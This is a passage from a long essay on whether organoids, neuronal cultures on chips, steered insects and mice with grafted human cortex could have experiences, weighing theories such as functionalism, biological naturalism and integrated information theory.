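*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) examined EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after hemispherotomy. After surgery, the connected side of the brain showed waking activity, but the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves in an overall pattern close to that of deep sleep, in some cases almost three years later. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but its activity did not slow significantly. This suggests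 that the isolated cortex slowed because it had lost input from the thalamus, brainstem and other deep structures.

This is fairly good evidence that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or much reduced, but it isn't conclusive, because people woken from this kind of sleep sometimes report dreams. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that the brain network associated with daydreaming and memory was still active in the eight isolated hemispheres they could analyse. They consider that network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that it can remain active under general anaesthesia, so the EEG result is more informative.

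The finding counts against the idea that today's organoids are conscious. An isolated hemisphere has a large, well-organised cortex that spent years in a body, yet it falls into a sleep-like state without input from lower in the brain. A few millimetres of tissue with no such past seem less likely to be conscious. Bayne is an author of both the islands paper and *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, and the two are consistent, since a brain might become an island of awareness after a normal life even if nothing could begin as one. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* likewise argues that a revived brain would be more likely to be conscious than an organoid. However, a laboratory can partly replace the chemicals the brainstem would release by adding others to the fluid around the tissue, and Arlotta's results show how much a change of fluid can alter the tissue's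 activity.

### Whether a game counts as a world

Unlike isolated tissue, hybrids exchange signals with a machine. Croxford and Bayne exempt organoids connected to a robot or a computer from their argument, because these need not violate either constraint. Kosik would also take the possibility of consciousness more seriously if organoids had more brain-like circuits and controlled robots in a closed loop. DishBrain and the CL1 already have closed loops, although they use flat cultures rather than organoids. It is unclear whether a game signal sent through a few dozen electrodes provides what isolated tissue lacks.

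The culture in Zhou and colleagues' food-finding task received little sensory information. The pulses before each move came at one of three rates, and a choice between three equally likely options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Over an episode of 30 moves, the culture therefore received at most 48 bits about the smell of food, as much as six typed characters. By comparison, a human optic nerve has about a million fibres.

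Still, no theory specifies a minimum number of bits, and some animals have very simple senses. What lies between the input and the output may matter more. Kosik gives the example of paralysed people who move a robotic arm through electrodes that record from a small number of neurons. A few electrodes are enough because the rest of the brain forms the intention to move, and a culture has no such brain behind its electrodes.

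DishBrain's feedback loop also starts late and runs only in short sessions, which seemed to leave no lasting learning. It falls well short of Croxford and Bayne's embodiment constraint, which concerns a history of interaction that shapes a brain as it develops. A culture that spent months in a simulated world from its first weeks would come much closer to meeting the constraint.

The loop matters more to the representation argument. If DishBrain's cultures really learned, then their response to the ball depended on the results of earlier responses, and that response moved the paddle. This is a basic way of using a signal as a sign of something. The Braille organoids did nothing similar, because only the software used their spikes to identify letters. But the constraint is easy to meet. Croxford and Bayne say that laptops and self-driving cars are clearly representational, and few people think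 that makes them conscious. Meeting the constraint removes an objection to consciousness in the culture but doesn't give a reason to believe in it.

Neural cultures meet none of the requirements of theories that base consciousness on bodily regulation. A culture gets the same warmth and nutrients whether it hits the ball or misses, so nothing in the game affects its survival. Engineers could change this by making the supply of nutrients depend on how well the culture plays. That would bring the system closer to having needs and, if these theories are correct, make suffering more likely.

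Biologists can also give neural tissue input and output without a computer. Lavazza describes organoids with simple eye structures that respond to light, and assembloids in which cortical tissue activates spinal tissue, which makes a piece of muscle contract. He says organoids can cause movement, but not yet purposeful movement. The sceptics' arguments would apply less clearly to tissue that sensed something and moved in response over a long period than to tissue that plays *Pong*.

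### How well supported the theories are

All of these verdicts depend on theories that have not done very well in tests. In 2025 *Nature* published the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of IIT and global workspace theory agreed in advance on experiments that could count against their own theory. The researchers showed 256 people pictures, such as faces and letters, and recorded their brain activity. Supporters of IIT had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture, but the researchers did not find this. Supporters of global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and that burst was mostly missing.

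Some other predictions held up, and neither camp gave up its theory. Even a clear win for one theory would not have settled whether organoids could be conscious, because the experiment tested where and when activity occurs in adult human brains, and an organoid has no front or back in the relevant sense. The experiment could not show whether a high Φ or a simple workspace would produce experience in something that is not a brain.

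The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen (not the Owen of the organoid paper) draw a harsher conclusion. In *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026, they answer that the theories have not. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that they think the theories' central claims are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". Both had also signed *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a comment directed at IIT.

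Goodale and Owen would rather start from careful experiments than from grand theories. Their main example is Owen's work with a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state. He asked her to imagine playing tennis while she lay in a brain scanner, and her brain responded as a healthy volunteer's would. No grand theory predicted this. That is a fair criticism of the theories, but the experimental approach is hard to apply to hybrids. The experiment worked because the patient understood English and other people could say what they experienced when they imagined tennis. A culture can't follow instructions, and there is no version of it that can describe its experience for comparison. Without theories, researchers would have even less basis for judging whether a culture is conscious.

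Surveys give only a rough idea of what researchers think. Jolien Francken and her colleagues surveyed 166 people at consciousness conferences in 2018 and 2019. The respondents disagreed considerably about how to define and study consciousness, though a majority thought that machines could have it. Scientists who work with organoids appear more dismissive of the question. Lavazza and Chinaia concluded from a 2023 survey, quoted by Wood and colleagues, that the scientific community does not yet consider the possibility of consciousness in a brain model "pertinent". These scientists know the tissue best, but they are not necessarily experts on theories of consciousness, and any restrictions on organoid research would affect their own work.

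## Whether living cells matter for experience

Theories of consciousness differ on whether something that isn't alive could be conscious. A computer could in principle have a global workspace, which some theories require, but it has no body to keep alive, which others require. Philosophers call this a dispute about the substrate, meaning the physical material and machinery that carry out a process. An abacus, a pocket calculator and a brain are different substrates that can do the same sum and get the same answer. If experience is also independent of its substrate, the living cells in a hybrid have no special importance, but if it depends on the substrate, they may be the main reason to think the hybrid might have experiences.

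### Four views of the substrate

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the material. It implies that two systems running the same computation either both have experiences or both lack them. A functionalist can deny that every computation feels like something. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that only some levels of the brain's processing come with experience, and it is unclear why only those do. Many people who build AI seem to assume functionalism. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 70% expected conscious AI by 2100.

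The philosopher Ned Block objected to functionalism in 1978. He imagined giving everyone in China a radio and a short list of instructions, so that each person did the job of one neuron for an hour. Together they would run the computation of a brain, but Block found it hard to believe that the population as a whole would have experiences of its own. Functionalists answer that if we didn't already know that brains are conscious, we would find it just as hard to believe that billions of cells passing charged atoms through their membranes could together have experiences.

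In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness would become more plausible if AI became more brain-like or life-like. A critical commentary, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, notes that he is open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive", so he requires life but doesn't insist on cells. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes his position as "substrate flexibility", which lies between functionalism and the view that consciousness must be biological.

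If experience requires life, which hybrids qualify depends on whether living cells are enough or the whole system must keep itself alive. If living cells are enough, every biohybrid robot qualifies, including a strip of muscle on gel. If only a self-maintaining organism meets the requirement, an insect with an implant qualifies but DishBrain, the culture of neurons that played *Pong*, does not, because the culture as a whole does nothing to keep itself alive. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of biology* (2023) suggests the stricter reading. It proposes that consciousness might depend on having "skin in the game", meaning that the system's existence depends on its actions.

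Every being known to be conscious is alive, but this is weak evidence that consciousness requires life. Until the 1950s, everything that could play a full game of chess was alive too. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that a simulated metabolism differs physically from a real one, but denies that this difference alone makes biology necessary for consciousness, because the simulation may perform a similar function. Seth can reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, but he would still need to explain why keeping something alive should produce experience, when it apparently doesn't in yeast.

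Block himself thinks experience may require certain physical mechanisms of neurons, which is different from requiring life. A liver cell is alive but lacks these mechanisms, and an artificial device might have them without being alive.

Integrated information theory (IIT) requires neither life nor neurons for experience, only the right physical loops. To simulate two cells that copy each other's last state, a computer can store two numbers in memory and have its processor update each in turn. The simulated cells affect each other, but the two places in memory do not, because every update passes through the processor, whose wiring is the same whatever program it runs. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues conclude that a conventional computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a whole brain. A chip whose components were physically connected like the brain's neurons could have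 as much experience as the brain. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, under IIT, a large enough grid of identical simple components would be more conscious than a person while doing nothing of interest, which many people find absurd. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

### The argument in *Nature*

Seth, Block and Tononi joined forces in autumn 2026 to write *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* for *Nature*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

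1. Intelligence means doing things, or performing functions. Consciousness is something else, so greater intelligence is not evidence of consciousness.
2. The brain is not just a computer made of living cells, so there is no good reason to assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness.
3. Several theories hold that consciousness depends on the substrate, and silicon AI lacks the substrate they require.

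They conclude that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. *Три причины, по которым ИИ не обладает сознанием* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian press report on the article, adds that they describe consciousness as what disappears in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. They also object to protecting AI just in case, because being uncertain is not the same as knowing nothing.

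Seth, Block and Tononi agree that chips lack something, but not on what it is. Seth thinks it is life, Block suspects it is a mechanism, and Tononi thinks it is a causal structure. Their disagreement does little to weaken the article's conclusion about today's AI, which follows if any one of them is right. But they agree only about conventional computers. A silicon chip physically wired like a brain might meet Tononi's condition but would not meet Seth's, and the article's conclusion about silicon does not settle what to think of neurons on a chip.

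In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming criticises the premise about intelligence. He argues that if intelligence covers "doing, or performing functions", it covers every ability that a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI. Research on people has linked consciousness to particular abilities, such as making information available throughout the mind and judging the reliability of one's own perceptions. If a machine had these abilities, they would count as more intelligence under this definition, however closely they resembled the human ones. Fleming objects that this rules out AI consciousness by argument instead of by experiment.

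Fleming is right that the definition is too broad. It would also weaken the case for sentience in animals such as bees, which depends heavily on their behaviour. Seth, Block and Tononi could reasonably answer that behaviour is better evidence in a creature with neurons, but then the premise about intelligence relies on the claim that the substrate matters and is no longer a separate reason. Fleming's criticism does not affect the other two premises, however, and a narrower distinction between solving problems and having experiences is still sound. Doubts about chatbots do not automatically apply to neuronal cultures, or the reverse, because a chatbot has much of the behaviour of a conscious being but no living cells, while a culture has the cells but hardly any of the behaviour.

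Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea argue that some overlooked feature of living brains may turn out to be crucial to consciousness, but it could be just as crucial to planning or imagination, so it seems arbitrary to suspect this only of consciousness. If scientists identified the feature, engineers might also be able to copy it in silicon. Hybrids could help test whether biological detail matters for abilities. If living cultures could do something that no artificial network of similar size could match, that would be evidence that it does. The food-finding cultures on the CL1 seemed to learn faster than a standard program, but this is at most a hint.

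Fleming also compares consciousness with the *élan vital*, the spark that some people once thought separated living from non-living things. Biologists gradually explained what living things do, and the spark became unnecessary. Fleming suspects the same will happen to the idea of a consciousness separate from all behaviour and function. But life always seemed to be a matter of what organisms do, such as growing and reproducing. Pain seems to involve more than its effects on behaviour, and a complete account of those effects might still leave out how it feels.

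### Block's meat machines

Block set out his view in a 2025 paper, *Can only meat machines be conscious?*, and explained it in January 2026 on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. He distinguishes roles from realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, such as adding two numbers, and a realizer is whatever carries it out, such as electronic circuits or gears and pulleys. Functionalists think experience depends on the role, but Block thinks it may also depend on the realizer.

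Block says we have to judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, because humans are the case we know about. We could extrapolate from the computations in our brains or from the mechanisms beneath them. If we go by computations, a sophisticated AI is more likely to be conscious than an insect, but if we go by mechanisms, the insect is more likely to be, because its neurons are much like ours. Block told Carroll that we have no reason to prefer either approach and that he would give each a probability of 50%. The *Nature* article states its conclusion more confidently, as one that the balance of theory and evidence "strongly suggests".

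One mechanism Block considers is the way neurons alternate between electrical and chemical signals. A signal travels electrically within a neuron, usually crosses to the next one chemically, and becomes electrical again. Some comb jellies, whose ancestors were among the first animals, have a nerve net that is almost purely electrical at one stage of life. Block points out that the animals that became more complex, including us, have electrochemical nervous systems. He says this is speculation. A simpler explanation is that chemical synapses make it easier for a network to learn and to suppress unwanted activity, so they could have led to complex animals by improving computation, whether or not they contribute anything to experience.

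People often defend Block's kind of view by saying that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Carroll replied that it would make a simulated person wet. Block then offered freezing as a better example. A computer can run the computations that describe a liquid turning into a crystalline solid without anything in it freezing. But if it runs the computations involved in reasoning, it arguably does reason. The dispute is about whether experience is more like freezing or reasoning, and Block thinks nobody knows.

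*Does consciousness require biology?*, a response to Block's paper, asks by what mechanism biology would matter, and argues that any realizer (the physical thing that carries out a function) has a causal role of its own at a lower level. For example, a chemical synapse takes in a spike and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. If a chip can do the same, nothing seems to be missing, unless the chemical has an important effect by some other route. This is a strong objection, since Block can't say what that effect would be. But it also changes what functionalists have to defend, because if the computation that matters includes events inside each synapse, copying only the spikes might not reproduce it, and a program that imitated only a person's conversation would reproduce even less of it.

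A neuronal culture already has the right mechanisms for experience, whatever they are, because its neurons have the same ion channels and chemical synapses as neurons in a brain. But those mechanisms may not play the role in a culture that they play in a brain.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for functionalism in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons in a person's brain one by one with chips that receive and send the same signals, until no living neuron is left. Because each chip does what its neuron did, the person behaves normally at every stage and still says that a ripe tomato looks bright red.

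If the finished silicon brain had no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron out of nearly 90 billion took the person from full experience to none. If it faded gradually, at some point the tomato looked only faintly pink, and the person was alert, sincere and reasoning well but wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that experience would most likely survive.

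A sceptic can reply that the person's report isn't independent evidence, because the chips guarantee that the person will say "bright red" whether or not the colour fades. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, people who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is damaged too, whereas the person with the chips reasons normally. A mistake by that person would therefore be stranger than any known case, though not impossible.

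A chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would soon cause the brain to behave differently, because neurons also respond to hormones, release substances that drift to distant cells, grow new branches and change which of their genes are active. A chip that copied all of this would be close to an artificial cell, and both Seth and Block could accept that a brain made of such cells might be conscious. The argument is therefore stronger against the view that only natural cells can support consciousness than it is in favour of the view that ordinary computers could be conscious.

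The person halfway through the operation is a hybrid. Real hybrids of this kind exist only at the edges of the nervous system. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve in place of missing cells in the inner ear, and its users hear. This is good evidence that people can have experiences through a sense organ that isn't alive. But the implant sends its signals to a living brain, and nobody has replaced a piece of human cortex with an equivalent circuit.

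Chalmers's argument also has to start from a brain that is already conscious. If engineers replaced every neuron in DishBrain with a perfect substitute, the argument would imply that the result had whatever experience the original culture had, which may have been none.

### Sentience in many materials

Rouleau and Levin defend a broader claim than Chalmers, since they don't start from a human brain. They think that mental functions, including sentience, may be substrate-independent, meaning they need no specific material. They see no sign that the mind comes from "unique magic properties of terrestrial protoplasm", and they think it highly unlikely that every sentient being in the universe uses the same circuits as humans.

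They are probably right about the circuits, since many researchers think octopuses are sentient even though their brains are very different from ours. But a process can occur in many materials without being possible in all of them. Water, wax and iron can all freeze, for example, but running a computation doesn't freeze anything. Finding learning and decision-making in many materials therefore doesn't by itself show that sentience is substrate-independent. One also has to show that sentience is a function, as learning is, and the other side denies this.

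Rouleau and Levin think hybrots, robots controlled by living neural tissue, are useful because researchers can build the tissue up part by part instead of taking an animal's brain apart. This could show which parts a network needs in order to learn or anticipate, but finding out which parts it needs in order to feel anything would require a way to detect feeling in the tissue.

### Replaying a brain's activity

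In 2022 the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum described a three-step thought experiment that challenges the view that experience comes from neurons firing in the right pattern.

1. A person looks at a picture while a device records exactly when each neuron in their brain fires.
2. Later, with the picture gone, the device makes every neuron fire again at the recorded moments.
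3. The researchers cut all the connections between the neurons, and the device replays the same pattern once more.

Many people would expect the person to see the picture again in step 2, since the brain is doing what it did before. But during the replay the device controls when each neuron fires, so the connections between neurons have no effect, and cutting them in step 3 doesn't change the firing. If the pattern of firing alone is enough for experience, then billions of separate cells, none of which affects any other, together see a picture. If it isn't, experience seems to depend on connections that were having no effect.

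Functionalists have a good answer to this version. Which computation a system runs depends on what it would have done with different input, as well as on what it actually does. A calculator that shows 4 whatever the user types isn't adding when someone happens to enter 2 + 2. During the replay, the neurons would fire in the same way whatever was in front of the person's eyes, so the brain isn't running the original computation, and functionalism doesn't imply that the person sees anything.

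*Does neural computation feel like something?* tests this answer further, using a simulated network. Suppose the device replays the recording while the subject looks at the same picture again. Every neuron would fire at the recorded moment anyway, so the device never has to intervene. But if the picture had been different, the device would have forced the neurons to repeat the old pattern. The computation is therefore no longer intact, although nothing unusual has happened to any neuron. A functionalist seems to have to say that the device took away the subject's experience without doing anything.

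One can accept that consequence. A device that never acts can still change what a system is able to do, just as a locked door prevents someone from leaving a room even if they never try it. But it is much harder to believe that such a device could change how a picture looks to that system. IIT faces a similar problem because it also counts what a system's parts could do, not only what they are doing. Block's view has less trouble with the idle device, since the cells' mechanisms all work normally, but it needs a further explanation of why disconnected neurons would not be enough.

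Engineers cannot do anything like a full replay in a culture because their electrodes are too few and too coarse to control each neuron. In DishBrain, the computer chose the pulses, but the cells' own connections shaped how the cells responded. The culture was therefore still computing in the sense that matters to functionalists, even if the computation was simple.

Replaying the pulses would be much easier than replaying the spikes, and it would have a different effect. Suppose researchers recorded every pulse that a culture received during a game of *Pong*, then delivered the same pulses again with the paddle disconnected. The neurons would still affect one another, and different pulses would still produce different responses. The only difference would be that the culture's activity no longer affected the game. This culture should be about as good a candidate for experience as one that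 is really playing, according to a theory that locates experience in the tissue's internal activity, but a worse one according to a theory that requires a system to act on its surroundings.

In 2019 researchers used light to activate small groups of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and the mice responded as if they had seen the striped pattern that normally activated those cells. The rest of each mouse's brain could still react to them. If finer control let a future device dictate every spike in a culture, the tissue would only display a pattern that the computer had chosen. It would still be alive, with all its natural mechanisms, but functionalism would give no reason to think it had the experience that belonged to the recorded activity.

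### Material without organisation

Living neurons and brain-like organisation occur together in animals, so it is hard to tell from studying animals which of the two is needed for experience. Hybrids and computers can have one without the other.

| | Organised like a brain | Not organised like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| **Living neurons** | Part-replaced brain, where some neurons remain | Neuronal culture |
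| **No living cells** | Digital copy of a brain | Ordinary chip |

The four views have different implications for these systems. In the table, the digital copy is an exact simulation running on a conventional computer.

| What experience needs | Neuronal culture | Part-replaced brain | Digital copy | Ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right computation | Possible, but no good evidence that it runs one | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious only with the right program |
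| Life | Living cells, but not a self-maintaining organism | Probably conscious while it regulates a living body | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Neural mechanisms | Has the mechanisms, but may lack other requirements | Depends on what the chips copy | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Integrated causal structure | Probably conscious to some degree | Depends on how the chips are wired | Almost no experience | Almost no experience |

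The digital copy has a brain's organisation without its material, and the culture has the reverse. Anyone who thinks the copy would be conscious because it works like a brain should give less weight to the culture's human cells. Those who think the copy would lack consciousness because it has no cells still need a reason to think the culture is conscious.

Living cells could be necessary for experience without being sufficient. A person under deep general anaesthesia has billions of living neurons with working ion channels and chemical synapses, connected just as they were an hour before, and usually has no experience. The cells also have to be active in the right way. If Seth, Block and Tononi are right about silicon, a cell culture meets one requirement for experience that a conventional computer does not, but it may not meet any of the others.

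Adding a requirement for consciousness that a culture already meets can't make the culture more likely to be conscious. It only improves the culture's case relative to machines that don't meet the requirement. The culture itself would be more likely to be conscious only if living cells could make up for missing organisation, so that simple tissue with the right mechanisms had some experience whatever it computed. Block's approach of extrapolating from mechanisms leaves room for this idea, but he has no strong evidence for it, and anyone who holds it would have to explain why anaesthetised brains seem to have no experience.

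Saad (2024) observes in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that people often think the prospects for conscious AI depend on whether consciousness is closely linked to biology. Hybrids show how much it matters what the link is. A company could connect a dish of 200,000 neurons to a large language model and truthfully call the result partly biological. But if the neurons only passed along a few signals, the language model would still run on ordinary chips, and it is hard to see how they could give it a mind.

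## Which part of a hybrid would have the experience

If a hybrid has experiences, they could belong to the living part alone or to the whole system, including the electronics. Philosophers call whatever has an experience its subject, and a hybrid could also have several subjects, or none. Which of these is true matters in practice. If only the cells in a culture had experiences, an engineer could replace the computer without affecting anyone, but if the computer were part of the subject, replacing it would be more like brain surgery.

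### Insects steered by implanted electrodes

The answer is clearest when the living part is a whole animal. In *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) steer darkling beetles through electrodes in each antenna and each wing case. A beetle that touches something with its left antenna normally turns right to avoid it. Pulses in the left antenna imitate a touch, so the beetle turns right, and pulses in both wing cases make it run forward. The beetle's own nervous system coordinates its leg movements.

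Cameras track the beetle, and a program compares its heading with the direction of the next point on a planned path. If the angle between them, θ, is 25 degrees or less, the program drives the beetle forward. If the angle is larger, it stimulates one antenna at a frequency of

f = 0.5 × θ

pulses a second, within limits of 10 and 40. An error of 60 degrees therefore produces 30 pulses a second, and a larger error produces a faster train of pulses and usually a sharper turn.

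Five beetles followed a wavy path just over a metre long. When the program updated its commands once a second, the beetles reached the end in 73% of runs and strayed from the path by about 12 mm on average. Steered insects often respond less and less to repeated stimulation. With continuous pulses, each stimulus turned the beetles 0.5 to 0.8 degrees less than the one before. Splitting each stimulus into four short bursts made the turns about 52% larger and, at the highest frequencies, slowed the decline by 30%. The beetles may have been learning to ignore the repeated signal (habituation), or the contact between electrode and tissue may have deteriorated.

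*Cyborg Insect Factory* (Lin, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to steer Madagascar hissing cockroaches. A robotic arm pushes electrodes into a soft membrane behind the shield that covers the front of the body, and assembly takes 68 seconds. When current flows on one side, the foreleg on that side contracts until the current stops, and the cockroach turns roughly 70 to 80 degrees. If insects have experiences, this method might feel like a cramp, and the earlier one like bumping into something.

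With either method, the insect is the only serious candidate for a subject. It had a complete nervous system before anyone attached the electronics, and the beetle's steering program does little more than multiply an angle by 0.5. A horse and its bridle do not become a single subject when a rider uses the bridle to steer. Several insects do not merge into one subject when they work as a team, either. Lin and colleagues had four cockroaches cover a patch of rough ground together, and if cockroaches can feel anything, that system contained four subjects.

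### The evidence that insects feel

Insects have nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli such as heat. Nociception doesn't require feeling, since people with severed spinal cords can still have reflexes to harmful stimuli they can't feel. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a simple reflex doesn't explain well.

One example is tending an injured spot. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched bees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. Bergstrøm (2026) reports in *Da forskerne svei følehornet til sirisser* that crickets also reacted as if in pain when researchers singed an antenna. In the cockroach species that Lin and colleagues use, heat causes agitation, escape attempts and hissing.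 According to *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research*, these reactions change under gabapentin, a drug that reduces responses to harmful stimuli in vertebrates.

Other findings concern moods, pleasure and lasting pain. Male fruit flies that have had no chance to mate seek out alcohol, according to *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. Vazquez (2026) reports in *¿Los insectos tienen emociones?* that bumblebees move their mouthparts and faces differently for tastes they like and dislike. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* describes ants that become oversensitive and react even to normally harmless stimuli. It also cites evidence that insects in the group containing ants and bees weigh a harmful stimulus against something they want.

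This evidence is not conclusive. A fixed circuit could direct grooming to a heated antenna, and gabapentin could quieten the nerves that detect heat whether or not the insect feels anything. *Honeybee Sentience* describes honeybees' responses to injury as protective reflexes that do not settle whether the bees feel pain. Trade-offs are harder to explain as reflexes, because the insect has to combine harm and reward in one decision, though a simple program could do that too. Researchers also know more about bees, flies and cockroaches than about beetles. Still, the evidence is of several kinds and comes from animals with senses, bodies and organised brains. A cockroach is therefore a much better candidate for sentience than a large culture on a chip, even though the two have about the same number of neurons.

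The device could therefore harm a sentient animal. Stimulating the wing cases makes a beetle go forward by triggering an escape response, so if beetles can feel fear, the stimulation may frighten them. When Lin and colleagues raised the voltage from 3.5 to 4 volts, nerves in the cockroach's neck fired 23.5% less, possibly because the current had damaged them, and the team settled on 3 volts. Other engineers have used high voltages to make insects respond again after they had stopped. Le and colleagues anaesthetised their beetles before inserting and removing the electrodes, although it is uncertain whether insects feel pain. This is sensible, but it protects the beetles only during surgery, because they have to be awake to be steered.

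### Mice with a human cortex

The number of subjects is less obvious when an animal receives neural tissue grown in a dish. The tissue gains a body and senses it lacked before, though the animal isn't strictly a hybrid because it has no synthetic part.

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) put human cortical organoids into the brains of newborn rats (*Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*). The rats' blood vessels supplied the grafts, which grew to about nine times their original size. Some of the human neurons fired when the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, and rats learned to lick for water when light activated the human cells. The rats still had most of their own cortex.

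In September 2026 the same Stanford laboratory, led by Sergiu Pașca, published a more drastic experiment. Kaganovsky and colleagues deleted a gene in mouse embryos so that most of the cortex and hippocampus never formed, and the mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. A few days later, the team placed four human cortical organoids in the empty space. Cottier reports in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* that each organoid contained about 100,000 neurons and that the four together grew to about four million within a few months. Their fibres reached the spinal column. The researchers call these mice xenocortical, and they call mice with the same deletion but no graft apallial.

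*Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) reports that after three months, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortical tissue in the seven mice the team measured. Waves of activity crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, much like activity in the cortex of a human fetus midway through pregnancy. The table compares the behaviour of the three groups.

| Test | Normal mice | Apallial mice | Xenocortical mice |
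|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering which parts of a maze they had explored | Above chance | Not above chance | Above chance |
| Linking two events separated by a gap | Normal | Impaired | Impaired |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | More | More | Least |
| Withdrawing from heat and touch | Similar | Similar | Similar |

The maze result suggests that the human tissue performed some of the missing cortex's functions. But one group can beat chance and another fail to even when their scores differ little, so comparing the scores directly would provide better evidence. The xenocortical mice avoided the centre of a chamber, a conventional sign of anxiety, more than the apallial mice did, so the graft seems to have changed their behaviour without simply making it more normal.

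Outside experts disagreed about the importance of the work. Simon Hippenmeyer, a neuroscientist in Austria, told Cottier that it was "absolutely transformative". Alysson Muotri praised the technology but said it was hard to separate the activity of the human neurons from that of the mouse neurons. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research called the mice "a highly artificial construct" and said that nobody can yet tell whether the tissue reproduces properties of a human brain. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said the study shows that the tissues are connected, but not that they function together. His point matters most for deciding how many subjects there are, because two tissues can be connected by fibres and still work largely separately.

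### One subject or two

There is a simple argument that a graft does not add a subject. Before the transplant, one animal could feel pain. If the organoid becomes part of that animal's nervous system, it is no longer separate, and there is still only one animal that can feel pain. Doctors have put new neurons into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, and nobody thinks these patients became two people.

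The argument depends on the graft being integrated with the animal's brain. A graft that stayed functionally separate could in principle become an island of awareness. Schäfer's doubt leaves this possibility open for the xenocortical mice, but their grafts' activity is so immature that the grafts probably have no experience of their own. Farahany and Seth suspect that these mice may have no experience at present, since most theories tie experience in mammals to a working cortex. But on Björn Merker's view, the mouse's own midbrain could be enough for experience. Neither view implies that the mouse contains a second subject.

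A single subject could still have different experiences from an ordinary mouse. The grafts contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, which rodents lack and which researchers have linked to social emotions in humans and a few other mammals. Farahany and Seth ask whether more mature grafts could give mice emotions with human-like properties, though they find no sign of human-like abilities so far. The cells' human origin alone is a poor reason to expect human experiences, because the cells receive signals from whiskers and paws and developed in an animal that has never heard language or seen a human face the way a baby does.

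In *When sentience becomes a moving target*, Lavazza (2026) worries more about changes in the animal's capacity to suffer than about human-like abilities. The experiment first removes structures that may support suffering and its expression, then adds immature tissue that keeps developing. The mouse might suffer more than before, or suffer as much but lose the usual ways of showing it. It might also have unfamiliar experiences that are hard to interpret. All three groups withdrew from heat similarly, but this does not rule out these possibilities, because an animal can pull its paw away even if it does not feel pain normally. Lavazza is right that this is a more pressing concern than a second mind in the graft, because the signs researchers use to judge the animal's welfare can become unreliable even if there is still only one subject.

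### The exclusion rule

A culture on a chip is not part of an animal, so it has no obvious subject of experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the most definite answer about where the subject's boundary would be. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ (the measure of integrated information) has experience.

Invented numbers show how the rule works.

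| System | Φ (invented) | Has experience? |
|---|---|---|
| One patch of the culture | 3 | No |
| The whole culture | 5 | Yes |
| Culture and computer together | 1 | No |

The combined system has low Φ because cutting the link between the cells and the computer loses only the little information the link carries, however complex the cells are. A conventional computer also has very little Φ of its own. So under IIT, if a culture on a chip has experiences, they almost certainly belong to the living part alone. If the culture consisted of several patches with few connections between them, each patch could be a separate subject.

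The same reasoning applies to the three organoids in the Bristol Braille study. Only the software combined their responses, and no signal passed from one organoid to another, so under IIT they could not have formed a single subject.

The exclusion rule has an odd consequence. If engineers kept adding connections between the culture and a suitable machine until the combined Φ rose from 4.9 to 5.1, the culture would abruptly stop being a subject and the larger system would become one, even though the cells had hardly changed. A case Ned Block described in 1978 is a problem for any rule of this kind. He imagined tiny intelligent beings in spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. Block thought that if these ships gradually replaced the matter in a person's brain, the person would still be conscious, despite being made partly of other conscious beings. If he is right, a hybrid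 could be a subject and contain living tissue that is also a subject.

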